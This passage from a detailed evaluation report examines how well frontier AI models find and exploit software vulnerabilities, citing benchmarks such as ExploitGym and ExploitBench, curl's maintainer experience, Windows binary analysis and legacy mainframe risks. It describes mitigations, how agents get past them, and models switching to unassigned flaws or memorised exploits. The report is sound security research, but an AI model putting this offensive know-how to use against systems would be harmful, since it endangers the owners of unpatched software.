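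The 94.2% is also less impressive than it looks, since it counts a finding as real even if someone had already reported it, or if the maintainers are unlikely to fix it because attackers can't normally reach the faulty code. Such findings show that the model read the code correctly, but they aren't new, usable vulnerabilities.

Severity ratings have fallen as people further from Anthropic have assessed the flaws. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that contractors had agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 cases. By May, reviewers were confirming only 62.4% of the high and critical ratings. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) later compared the model's ratings with those of the software's maintainers. Of the findings both had rated, the model put 91.5% in the top two levels and the maintainers put 51.3% there. The percentages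 cover different groups of flaws, so they don't form a proper trend, and maintainers may have reasons to play down flaws in their own work. But maintainers also know best whether an attacker can reach the faulty code, so their ratings are probably more accurate.

Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, also questioned the confirmation rate. Anthropic's public ledger listed 247 findings as withdrawn or duplicate and only 202 as fixed, while the dashboard showed 421 fixes. Part of this criticism is weak, because Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when someone edits the details and a new entry replaces it. But he was right to be suspicious of the totals, because Anthropic lowered three of them in November after discovering that many of its reports duplicated its own earlier findings.

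In June, security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. Anthropic says that publishing unfixed flaws would help attackers. It does publish a digital fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so that outsiders can later check that the report hasn't changed. But a fingerprint can't show that a flaw is real or serious, and the details of most findings are still secret.

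Some partners have fixed the flaws the model found in their own software, which is better evidence that the flaws were real. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, so the increase may not be due to the model alone.

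The dashboard lists about 95 entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, including two for open62541, a library that industrial machines use to communicate. Roughly a quarter of the entries concern problems other than memory errors, such as forged certificates, bypassed logins and commands injected into database queries. The models can therefore find some logic flaws, but these are familiar types of flaw in open-source code, and a model can recognise them without knowing a particular business's private rules.

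The dashboard does not list the age of the flaws. Carlini and colleagues wrote that many of the flaws they found were ten or twenty years old, but gave no breakdown. Without one, nobody can tell whether the models find more flaws per line in old code than in new, or find more old flaws only because so much of the code is old.

### Tests by outside researchers

A count of real discoveries can't show how many flaws a model missed. Benchmarks can, because the testers know what is there to find.

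*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 344 vulnerabilities that developers had already disclosed and fixed: 103 in V8, which runs JavaScript in Chrome; 104 in SpiderMonkey, which does the same in Firefox; and 137 in the Linux kernel. For each one, an AI agent had to produce an input that triggered the flaw. The testers ran the input on the vulnerable, fixed and latest versions of the software, and another language model judged whether it had triggered the right flaw. Of the successes the judge accepted, 99.1% were genuine, and it accepted 97.2% of all genuine successes.

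The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, solved 58% of the 344 tasks. GLM-5, which anyone can download, solved only 13, or about 4%. Opus 4.6 solved most of the tasks it completed but often ran out of time. The evaluation did not include Mythos Preview or any later Anthropic model.

SEC-bench Pro tests whether an agent can reproduce a known flaw, which is easier than looking for one that may not exist. Some of the original reports may also have been in the models' training data. However, each target has millions of lines of code, and the agents had to produce an input that triggers the flaw, not just a plausible description of it. The work also uncovered two previously unknown vulnerabilities in V8, and Google paid a $20,000 reward for one of them. The best models can evidently handle large and complex programs, but the benchmark covers modern, actively maintained ones.

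Another test found that models raised many false alarms. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) gave six general-purpose models 150 samples of C, Java and Python code, about half of them flawed, and asked whether each was flawed. Their summary gives a false-alarm rate of 10–50%, while their detailed results range from 15% to 46%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 92% of the flawed samples but also flagged 43% of the sound ones. In C, the main language of old operating systems, four of the six models caught at least 95% of the flaws, but at least 42% of their alarms were false.

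The researchers have a stake in this result because they work for SuperIntel, which is developing specialised security models. SuperIntel's own defensive model ranked first, with a false-alarm rate of 9.7%, and the researchers conclude that the field needs specialised models of this kind. They took the samples from an existing public collection, which gave them less room to favour their own product, but an independent team should repeat the test before anyone relies on the ranking.

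The result is compatible with Anthropic's confirmation rate of more than 90% because the two percentages measure different things. Dahiya and colleagues report the share of sound samples that a model wrongly flags, while Anthropic reports the share of reviewed findings that turn out to be real. Real programs have far more sound functions than flawed ones, so false alarms can far outnumber correct ones. In a program with 10,000 functions, 20 of them flawed, a model with Sonnet 4.6's error rates would correctly flag about 18 and wrongly flag about 4,300, so fewer than one alarm in 200 would be real.

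Anthropic's scaffold avoids most of this problem because the model can run the program and has to support its claim with an input that works. In the SuperIntel test, the models had to judge each sample by reading it. The number of false alarms therefore depends heavily on whether a model can run the code to check its findings. This is a serious limitation for some legacy systems, which are hard to reproduce. An outsider can run OpenBSD on a laptop, but would struggle to build a working copy of a bank's ledger with its mainframe, data and the other systems it depends on.

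### What happened at curl

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and a great deal of other software uses its code. It grew out of a small tool from 1996, and Daniel Stenberg has led the project almost from the start. Because he publishes detailed accounts of the reports he receives, curl offers the best public record of AI searches from a maintainer's point of view.

In May 2026, Stenberg received the results of a Mythos search of 178,000 lines of curl's code. Someone else had run the search because he did not have access to the model. It reported five vulnerabilities. The maintainers judged three to be false alarms, one to be an ordinary bug and one to be a low-severity vulnerability. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing" and said he saw no evidence that it was much better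 than earlier tools.

SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reported that others in the industry thought the result reflected curl's security rather than the model's weakness. Stenberg's own account gave this view some support, because he wrote that few projects do as much for security as curl does.

Both explanations look weaker after the rest of the year. Stenberg's *Actual curl rewrites in rust* reports that the maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in curl during 2026 by November. The tracking site stack.watch's *Curl Haxx Curl* (2026) lists nine for all of 2025. Stenberg describes an avalanche of reports, many from people using AI models. More people were looking, and some of the flaws may have been in new code, but curl clearly held far more undiscovered flaws than the May result suggested. AI tools helped find many of them, which counts against the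 view that their abilities were mostly marketing. But the May search had probably missed most of them, so owners of old software shouldn't take a nearly clean report from one search as proof that few flaws remain.

Of the 81, 14 (17%) were mistakes that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented. In Android, the share of memory errors was once 76%. curl's maintainers have used fuzzers and other automatic checks for years, so they may already have removed most of the memory errors that were easy to find. If so, searching only for memory errors would miss most of the remaining flaws in similar software.

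In November, Anthropic's new OSS-Scanner service, which searches open-source projects that sign up for it, sent curl 45 vulnerability reports. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five, all low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not even bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. Stenberg explains in *Scrutinize our assessments* that the project now handles minor reports in public, so anyone can check these decisions.

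Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a genuine fault, which is close to Anthropic's overall confirmation rate, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. Stenberg thinks the reports are good but label too many bugs as vulnerabilities. He adds that curl had recently raised its own threshold for calling a bug a vulnerability, and that the AI reports tend to concern problems no user has run into. The scanner's severity ratings were not much exaggerated, since 44 of the 45 were low.

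These figures shouldn't be applied to all of Anthropic's 37,966 suspected flaws. Few projects have had as much scrutiny as curl, and projects with less may well have more serious flaws left to find. Even in curl, the scanner found an important flaw, which an Anthropic researcher reported on 15 September. It was in how curl handles uploads over HTTP/2, a newer version of the web's main protocol. Stenberg called it one of the worst in a long time and rated its severity high. An attacker who controlled the server could in principle run code on the user's machine, though only under conditions that Stenberg considers very hard to meet. The maintainers brought forward their next release to fix it, and that release also fixed 21 less serious vulnerabilities, according to *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026).

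HTTP/2 dates from the 2010s, so this flaw can't have been in curl's original code. A thirty-year-old project can have its worst flaw in one of its newer parts, which is another reason to want each flaw's age as well as the program's.

### Whether people or smaller models could do the same

Anthropic chose the OpenBSD and FFmpeg flaws because they were interesting, so these examples can't show what a typical finding is like. At the time, Anthropic could discuss only the small share of its findings that maintainers had already fixed. The later counts and curl's experience partly fill this gap, and they suggest that the typical finding is more modest.

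A harder objection to answer is that nobody has given human experts the same money and the same code. For $20,000, a company might hire a good auditor for a few weeks, who might also find something in OpenBSD. The nearest comparison comes from curl. Stenberg reports in *The 2022 curl security audit* (2022) that a team of experts spent several hundred hours examining the program and found two vulnerabilities, along with some less serious problems. The Mythos search found one vulnerability in May 2026, but the model examined a later version after years of further checks, and nobody has published what that search cost. The numbers are also too small to show whether the experts or the model are better at finding flaws.

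Anthropic has a clearer comparison between its own models. Carlini and colleagues gave each model one attempt at each of about 7,000 entry points into roughly 1,000 open-source projects that already undergo continuous fuzzing. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each caused about 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest categories, while Mythos Preview caused 595. This suggests that Mythos Preview is better at finding faults, by a factor of about two on this measure. The models differed more in what they could do with the faults they found.

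Others have argued that Mythos Preview isn't needed to find such flaws, because much smaller and cheaper models can recognise them when shown the relevant code. There is some indirect support for this, since Anthropic is not the only organisation that can make such discoveries. Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, notes that the security company AISLE had found and fixed a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it.

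But showing a model the right function makes the task much easier, because the hard part is knowing which of FFmpeg's many functions to examine. In the OpenBSD case, the model also had to connect two errors that each looked harmless. A small model's success means little unless the testers also show it sound code, since a model that calls everything vulnerable would recognise every flaw. This is a real concern, because even some large models flagged more than two thirds of the samples in the SuperIntel test.

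The argument is stronger if someone automates the search around the small model. A program could show the model every function in turn, then test each flaw it reports by running the code. This would be practical for an old pump controller if its software is small and the attacker has a copy that can be run safely. It would work much less well for a bank's ledger, because the attacker might have no copy to run and only someone who knows the bank's rules could tell a flaw from intended behaviour.

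## How well models turn a flaw into a working attack

The best models can build working exploits for a large minority of known memory errors when testers switch off the usual mitigations, but they succeed much less often when the mitigations are on. This difference matters for legacy systems because a program built before a mitigation existed usually runs without it.

### Why a flaw is not yet an attack

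A flaw usually gives an attacker far less than they want. The FFmpeg flaw, for example, lets someone write a few bytes in the wrong place. To take over the program, they would have to find something worth overwriting that those bytes can reach, know where it is, and change it without crashing the program. Many flaws allow only reading or only writing, so the attacker has to combine several. The exploit should also be reliable, because a failed attempt may crash the machine and alert its owner.

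ExploitBench, a test built by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, divides turning a flaw into a working attack into 16 capabilities that software can check, from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code. It uses 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that every model tested could reach or trigger the flaws, and that Mythos Preview ran arbitrary code with 21 of them. The only other model to do so used a proprietary scaffold and succeeded with two.

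Cheng and colleagues work for Anthropic, though the benchmark's creators verified the results. The research organisation Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, also concluded that Mythos Preview was a big jump in exploitation ability. Early comparisons could miss this jump because the leading models already scored close to the maximum on older tests. Epoch AI's conclusion relies partly on ExploitBench, so it is not fully independent confirmation.

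### What mitigations do and why old builds lack them

Memory shuffling is one of several common mitigations. Another is the stack canary, a secret value placed next to important data. An overflow that reaches the data also changes the canary, and the program stops when it finds that the canary has changed. A sandbox confines a program so that an attacker who takes it over still can't reach the rest of the machine.

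Carlini and colleagues distinguish between hard barriers and tedium. The difference is whether extra work can get an attacker past the defence. Extra work can get an attacker through a long series of fiddly steps, but it doesn't help if they need a secret address that nothing reveals.

Old software often lacks these defences because many of them have to be added when the program is built. The compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, inserts the canaries. It also has to prepare the program to run from any location in memory, or the operating system can't fully randomise where it loads. A payroll program compiled in 1995 and never rebuilt has neither defence, even on a new computer.

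Rebuilding an old program can be difficult. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) had to deal with missing components and incompatible tools before some of their test programs would compile, even though those programs came from popular open-source projects. An owner who has lost the source code can't rebuild at all. Even fairly recent software lacks the newest defences. V8's own sandbox has been on by default only since about 2024, so a ticket machine with a Chromium browser from 2022 probably runs without it.

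It is unclear how many systems in use lack which mitigations. Age is only a rough guide, as a flaw in FreeBSD shows.

### The FreeBSD flaw

Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a free, still-maintained operating system that many servers run. FreeBSD's code for NFS, a system for sharing files over a network, copied up to 400 bytes from an incoming message into a space with room for 96. The flaw let anyone on the internet who could reach an affected server take complete control of it without logging in.

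The attack was much easier because the compiler hadn't added a canary to the vulnerable function. FreeBSD's developers had compiled the kernel with an option that protects only functions containing arrays of characters, and this function's array held whole numbers. FreeBSD also doesn't load its kernel at a random location, so an attacker could predict where its code was.

Carlini and colleagues say they might have judged the flaw unexploitable from the source code alone, because they would have expected a stack canary. Only a working exploit showed that the canary was missing. An owner who records stack protection as enabled on an old system may also be assuming a defence that is missing.

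Mythos Preview found and exploited the flaw in several hours, with no human help after the initial request. According to Carlini and colleagues, an outside company had exploited the same flaw using Opus 4.6, but only with human guidance. The case is good evidence that Mythos Preview can work alone, but because the main mitigations were absent, it is poor evidence that the model can defeat mitigations.

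### Anthropic's other tests

The largest difference between Anthropic's models came from a test on Firefox 147. According to *Firefox 147*, a summary of the test as described in Anthropic's system card, each model made five attempts at each of 50 groups of crashes. The model had to read a secret and copy it to another place, which JavaScript alone doesn't permit. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 2 of its 250 attempts (0.8%) and Mythos Preview in 181 (72.4%). Mythos Preview gained partial control in another 29 attempts.

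Those are 181 successful attempts, not 181 different flaws. Mozilla had already fixed the flaws in Firefox 148, and the test version ran without the browser's process sandbox, which an attacker would still have had to escape on a real user's computer. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview has also built browser exploits that do escape the sandbox, in one case by combining four flaws, but they withheld the details because the flaws were still unfixed.

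In the test on about 7,000 entry points, Mythos Preview caused about twice as many mild crashes as earlier models. To measure progress towards an exploit, testers also graded the worst crash each model caused on a five-level scale, from a basic crash at level 1 to complete control over what the program does next at level 5. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached level 3 once, but no higher. Mythos Preview reached levels 3 and 4 a handful of times and level 5 on ten targets, all fully patched.

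Ten of the 7,000 attempts, or one in 700, ended in a takeover, with only one attempt at each entry point. That rate is low, but an attacker who can make thousands of attempts needs only one success that matters. Models also improved much more at the top of the ladder than at the bottom.

A later model, Claude Opus 5, showed the same gap between finding and exploiting flaws. SecurityWeek reported that it was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws in this kind of test but well behind at exploiting them. Anthropic said it had avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks. A model's score on one skill is therefore a poor substitute for a test of the other.

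Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux memory errors from 2024 and 2025. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of its attempts on these produced an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. One exploit they describe combined several flaws, took less than a day and cost under $2,000. The two exploits they published need a permission that most well-secured machines disable. In a few cases the model referred to published instructions for the same flaw, so the result partly measures what it remembered.

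All of these exploits work only if the attacker can already run programs on the machine. Mythos Preview also found Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not turned any of them into a working exploit. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's layers of defence.

The model also failed on a virtual machine monitor, a program cloud companies use to keep customers apart when they share a computer. The flaw was in one of the few parts that bypass the protections of a memory-safe language. A malicious customer could easily have used the flaw to crash the host computer, but the model could not produce an exploit that took control of it. Both failures involve modern, heavily defended software, so they are little evidence that an old server with few of the same defences would be safe.

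### ExploitGym

Anthropic chose which of these results to publish, and outsiders can't yet check many of them. ExploitGym is better evidence because university researchers designed it, it covers models from several companies, and it is large enough to show how often exploitation fails.

Wang and colleagues collected 898 known flaws: 520 in ordinary programs such as FFmpeg and OpenSSL, 185 in V8, and 193 in the Linux kernel. For each one, an AI agent received the source code, the compiled program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the fix. The agent had two hours to run code with privileges it should not have had, and prove it by retrieving a secret "flag". Another AI agent then read the record of the attempt to check that the exploit used the intended flaw.

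In the main test, Wang and colleagues switched mitigations off. Afterwards they switched mitigations on and repeated the tasks that each agent had solved.

| Model | Solved with mitigations off (of 898) | Solved again with mitigations on | Flags captured through any flaw, mitigations off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 226 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 210 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | 65 |
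| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 | 9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 11 |

Even the best agent failed on more than four fifths of the tasks. Some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit, and nobody knows how many, because not every task has a known solution. The two-hour limit was also too short for Mythos Preview, which was still solving new tasks at the end of a six-hour version. Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about 30 minutes in that version. Including the six-hour runs, the agents together solved 239 different tasks, or 27%.

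Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 deserves less weight than the gap between these two models and the rest. Anthropic ran its own model, and only a Claude-based judge checked the results. Cheng and colleagues write that all models had identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues write that Mythos Preview received an extra file of instructions. GPT-5.5 did better on the Linux kernel, with 22 successes to Mythos Preview's 12. Wang and colleagues regard success on the kernel as the strongest sign of advanced ability, because the kernel gives little feedback after a crash and other programs constantly disturb its memory.

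The costs are low. Running GPT-5.5 cost an estimated $34.55 per task on average, so the whole benchmark cost about $31,000, or roughly $260 per working exploit with failures included. In the earlier example, an obscure application became worth attacking when an exploit cost $1,000. But $260 is the average for whichever flaws turned out to be exploitable, and it doesn't include the cost of finding them. An attacker targeting one particular system may find that none of its known flaws can be exploited.

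These figures are for models without their usual safeguards. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's standard filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task. A criminal with an ordinary account therefore has much less help than the table suggests, unless they can bypass the filters or use an unfiltered model. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models at Mythos Preview's level to become widely available within six to twelve months.

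### How much mitigations help

With mitigations on, Mythos Preview repeated 29% of its successes and GPT-5.5 repeated 18%. The test somewhat exaggerates the mitigations' effect, because an agent that solves a task once may fail the next time by chance. But chance is unlikely to explain why the four weakest models went from 38 successes between them to none.

The scores in the first column are the better guide for an old build without mitigations. They suggest that more models can exploit such software, and that their attacks succeed more often. A model that poses almost no threat to an up-to-date server may still occasionally exploit a program built before stack canaries and memory-layout randomisation.

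It is harder to say whether defences that merely make attacks tedious weaken more than hard barriers, because ExploitGym has no matching set of tedious defences for comparison. Wang and colleagues tested memory shuffling, canaries, V8's sandbox and a restriction on what ordinary Linux users can reach. Carlini and colleagues count kernel memory shuffling as a hard barrier, and most of the others also work mainly by denying the attacker something. The results therefore show that such barriers still stop most exploits.

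The evidence about tedium comes from individual cases. In ExploitBench, Mythos Preview built an unusually reliable exploit for a V8 flaw, using a plan that Seunghyun Lee and another expert had considered but dropped as too complex. Carlini and colleagues also cite professional testers who said that some of the exploits the model wrote in hours would have taken them weeks. Both cases fit the claim that complexity now gives less protection, but neither measures how much less.

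Hard barriers also seem to weaken as models improve. Mitigations stopped 94% of GPT-5.4's successful exploits, 83% of GPT-5.5's and 71% of Mythos Preview's. In V8, Mythos Preview repeated 17 of its 38 successes with the defences on, while GPT-5.5 repeated 3 of 27. Agents sometimes got past memory shuffling by trying the remaining possibilities until one worked. This kind of barrier works partly by making an attack tedious, so its strength depends on how many possibilities there are to try.

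### When the agent uses a different flaw

Agents often captured the flag without using the flaw they were given. Mythos Preview did this 69 times and GPT-5.5 90 times. Usually they noticed a more useful flaw near the intended one while studying the code. Less often, an agent decided that the intended flaw was unexploitable and searched the program for another, a few times by running a fuzzer.

Wang and colleagues don't count these as successes because they want to compare agents on the same flaws. An attacker has no reason to care which flaw works. On that measure, Mythos Preview took over the target in 25% of tasks and GPT-5.5 in 23%.

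Wang and colleagues add that agents may already have information about flaws in older versions of a program. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a clear case from ExploitBench. Astra failed to exploit the 2023 V8 flaw that testers had given it. It then recalled a different flaw, published in 2024, that the old version also contained, and used it to take control.

Memorised answers like this inflate test scores, but they also add to the danger for the owner of an unpatched system, because the model can use everything it has memorised about the version they run. The longer a product goes without fixes, the more of its published flaws a model may have memorised. If a custom program has no published flaws, the attacker has to start by finding one.

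### Scores since May

Later models score higher on ExploitGym, but under different conditions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's launch announcement from September, includes these results:

| Model | ExploitGym | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | 100% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 30.4% | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | 78.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 28.4% | not given |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 70% |

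OpenAI lists the Mythos scores under the name Fable. Anthropic reports in the system card for the 5.1 models that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on ExploitGym, ExploitBench and the Firefox 147 test.

Astra's 42.4% and GPT-5.5's 13% (120 successes out of 898) come from different test conditions, so they don't show that the ability tripled in a few months. OpenAI used a revised version of the benchmark with 869 tasks and gave its models no time limit. Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* gives a score of 25.95% for GPT-5.5, nearly double its result in the original study. Because the model's name is the same, most of that increase probably comes from the test conditions.

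The comparison between Astra and Sol is more reliable because OpenAI tested both without the time limit. Astra solved about 40% more tasks than Sol and used far fewer tokens, the units of text that determine much of the cost. Time limits can also change the gap between models. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 was close to Mythos 5 with a two-hour limit but fell behind with a six-hour one.

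Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is less impressive than it looks, because Astra had to complete an exploit for each flaw in only one of five attempts, and OpenAI warns that exposure to old flaws may have inflated the result. OpenAI therefore made a new version with 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. On these, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%, or 11.5% when Sol ran into fewer limits on the length of its attempts. Some of the new flaws may not allow full control, so 100% may be out of reach. Astra also found two previously unknown flaws during this test and used them in its exploits.

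OpenAI gives no separate ExploitGym score for Astra with mitigations on, but its tests on well-defended products partly fill this gap. Experts supervised Astra but were not allowed to give it ideas, and it had the source code and up to 64 helper agents. After 29 hours, it had built an exploit that broke out of a browser's sandbox. The experts then found that the browser build it had attacked lacked some of the defences in the public release. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the public release, so the extra defences evidently slowed it but did not stop it.

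Astra also took control of an operating system with strong defences within 12 hours. Like Mythos Preview's Linux exploits, this attack started with the ability to run programs on the machine, so it doesn't show that the model can break into such a machine from outside.

The security company Irregular got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. Astra did not succeed against any fully hardened target, meaning one with all its defences in place. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and that neither model solved any of the hardest group.

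OpenAI and Irregular may have meant different things by "hardened", and OpenAI's experiments gave Astra a lot of time and computing power. Two successes on products OpenAI chose show that strong defences can fail, but Irregular's larger set suggests that they still usually hold.

### Flaws that need little exploiting

Canaries, memory shuffling and sandboxes mostly defend against memory errors. They do little against a logic flaw, which may need hardly any exploit code. In the earlier example of a ledger that accepts any account number, the attacker only has to enter someone else's. A modern rebuild of the ledger would be just as exposed.

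Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview found several ways to log in to web applications without a password or to become an administrator. They gave no details because the flaws had not yet been fixed. Cheng and colleagues tested models on 12 smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold money and pay it out according to fixed rules. Real attackers had exploited all 12 since January 2026, after the models' training data ended. With eight attempts at each contract, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 in a simulation and took the equivalent of $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model.

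Smart contracts are unusually good targets for this kind of test because they are typically short and an attacker can rehearse the theft on an exact copy until it works. That would be hard to do with a bank's ledger.

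## Software without source code and in rare languages

A lack of source code no longer protects a program much if an attacker can copy and run it. University researchers have used models to find dozens of previously unknown flaws in Windows without Microsoft's source code, and Microsoft has confirmed them. There is much less evidence for mainframes and COBOL, where an attacker usually has no copy to study and models have misread a good deal of the code researchers gave them.

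### What compiling removes

Programmers write source code, and a compiler translates it into machine code, the instructions that a processor carries out. The compiler discards whatever the processor doesn't need. Suppose a payroll program contains the line "net pay = gross pay − tax", with a comment explaining why pensioners are an exception. The compiled program contains only an instruction to subtract one stored number from another, without the names or the comment. The compiler may also have merged this step with others to make the program faster. Many vendors then "strip" the program before shipping it, which removes the remaining list of function names.

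Reverse engineers work back from the machine code. A disassembler turns it into readable instructions, and a decompiler rebuilds an approximation of the source with invented variable names such as "v4". An engineer can work out that v4 is gross pay by following it through the program, but can't recover the programmers' comments, because the compiled file doesn't contain them.

Even a good reconstruction may leave out what makes the code dangerous. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (Lee, Kim and Zhang, 2026) describes a flaw in a Windows printing service. The faulty function looks up a block of memory, releases it, reserves a new block and copies data into the new one. This works if the service handles one request at a time. But Windows lets several requests run the function at once, so one request can release a block that another is about to write to. Nothing in the function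 shows that requests can overlap, so an analyst has to learn this from elsewhere in Windows.

### Anthropic's claims about closed software

In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview first reconstructed plausible source code from a stripped program. Carlini and colleagues then gave the model the reconstruction and the original program, and told it to look for flaws in the reconstruction and check them against the original. This check is necessary because the reconstruction can contain mistakes, so a flaw found there may not exist in the original.

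They report that this method found flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems. Some let an attacker crash servers remotely, and others gave an ordinary user full control of a desktop computer. The model also found flaws in phone firmware (the software built into the device) that gave the researchers full control of smartphones.

Outsiders could check very little of this. In April no vendor had fixed any of the flaws, so Anthropic withheld the details. It promised to publish the details of at least two flaws later, a way past a phone's lock screen and a way to crash an operating system remotely. On 17 July, the post still listed both only as digital fingerprints. Anthropic allows up to 135 days between reporting a flaw and publishing it, so the delay alone is not suspicious.

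### An independent test on Windows

The study by Lee and colleagues at the University of Illinois is better evidence because Microsoft confirmed the flaws. They built an agent called SLYP and tested it on 20 components of Windows services that run with more privileges than an ordinary user has. Other programs can call 379 functions in these components, and 64 of those functions had flaws caused by overlapping requests.

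The evaluation compared SLYP with two general coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The agents first had to identify the vulnerable functions. Then, for 40 combinations of functions that could trigger a flaw, they had to write a small program that crashed the service.

| Model | Agent | Vulnerable functions found (of 64) | False alarms | Confirmed by a crash (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
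| GPT-5.4 | SLYP | 64 | 2 | 23 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex, basic tools | 61 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex, SLYP's tools | 64 | 7 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | SLYP | 64 | 4 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code, basic tools | 49 | 17 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code, SLYP's tools | 62 | 4 | 26 |

The general agents found most of the vulnerable functions with only a decompiler and a few other basic tools. A conventional analysis program built for this type of flaw found at most 35, with 216 false alarms. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model tested, found 42 when it ran inside SLYP.

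Confirming the flaws was much harder. Neither general agent confirmed any until the researchers let it run its programs on a live Windows machine and see the results. With that tool alone, each confirmed 13. Adding the rest of SLYP's tools, which include information about how to start each service and what input it expects, raised Codex to 22 and Claude Code to 26. *Veritas* (2026), another project on stripped programs, similarly concludes that models find flaws more reliably when they start from evidence that other tools have extracted from the program and confirm suspected flaws by running it.

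The perfect scores overstate the agents' ability. The researchers compiled the list of 64 flaws from those the three agents found and those other people had already reported, so a flaw that everyone missed would not lower any agent's score. They also gave each agent three runs per component and kept the best, and they turned on a Windows setting, normally off, that helps testers by making memory errors show up immediately. Turning a crash into an exploit would also take further work.

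The discoveries are harder to dispute. Lee and colleagues reported 39 previously unknown flaws to Microsoft, eight of them in the Windows kernel and its drivers. By the time of the paper, 23 had entries in the public CVE catalogue and Microsoft had paid $203,000 in rewards, though it had marked one of the 39 as a duplicate. The team used models weaker than Mythos Preview, so an attacker would not have needed the most restricted model to find flaws of this kind.

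Windows is a convenient target, however, because anyone can install it and Microsoft publishes files that restore many of the function names. Lee and colleagues used these files. The company that wrote a pump controller's software in 1996 probably published no such files. The study shows that models can work without source code, but because it covered current versions of Windows, it doesn't show how well they handle software built with outdated compilers or for outdated processors, as much legacy software is.

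### Smaller programs with no names at all

*CrackMeBench* (David and Gervais, 2026) tested models on puzzle programs that accept only the right password, serial number or file. The model has to work out from the machine code what the program will accept. For the main part of the test, the researchers wrote 12 such programs, each 17 to 54 lines long, and stripped them of symbols. The models had standard reverse-engineering tools, five minutes and three answers per puzzle.

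GPT-5.5 solved 11 of the 12, Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven and Kimi K2, a Chinese model, solved five. They did much worse on eight older puzzles by other people, solving three, two and one respectively, even though solutions to some of these may be online. Most of the older programs are larger, and five minutes is very little time to work on them. An attacker with a real target could let a model work for days, so the results on the older puzzles probably understate what the models can do.

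One of the puzzles GPT-5.5 solved contained a miniature machine language that the researchers had invented. The model can't have learned the language from existing programs, so it must have worked out the rules from the code that interprets them. This is some evidence that rarity alone doesn't make a language too hard for a model. However, the whole program was 39 lines long, and a bank's ledger software may run to millions.

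The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also includes reverse engineering among its 95 tasks. Some of the tasks involve device firmware without source code. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.5 slightly outperformed Mythos Preview on the expert-level tasks. But those tasks also cover exploit writing and breaking weak encryption, so the average doesn't measure reverse engineering alone.

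### How mainframe flaws differ from memory errors

Many banks run their COBOL programs on mainframes, which are large computers built to process huge numbers of transactions reliably. COBOL programmers state the size of each piece of data in advance and seldom handle memory addresses directly, so they have fewer chances to make the memory errors that are common in C. A COBOL program compiled without range checks can still read past the end of a table, and the operating system contains lower-level code with its own risks. But many of the flaws that matter most to a bank are probably not memory errors.

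Some vulnerabilities are in the access rules. A mainframe typically keeps a central list of who may read each file and run each program. Suppose that in 1998 an administrator let every employee read the payroll file for a weekend test, and nobody withdrew the permission. A model could examine the payroll program line by line and find nothing wrong, because the mistake is in the list. Configuration can cause similar problems, for example if a test system with weak passwords shares storage with the live one.

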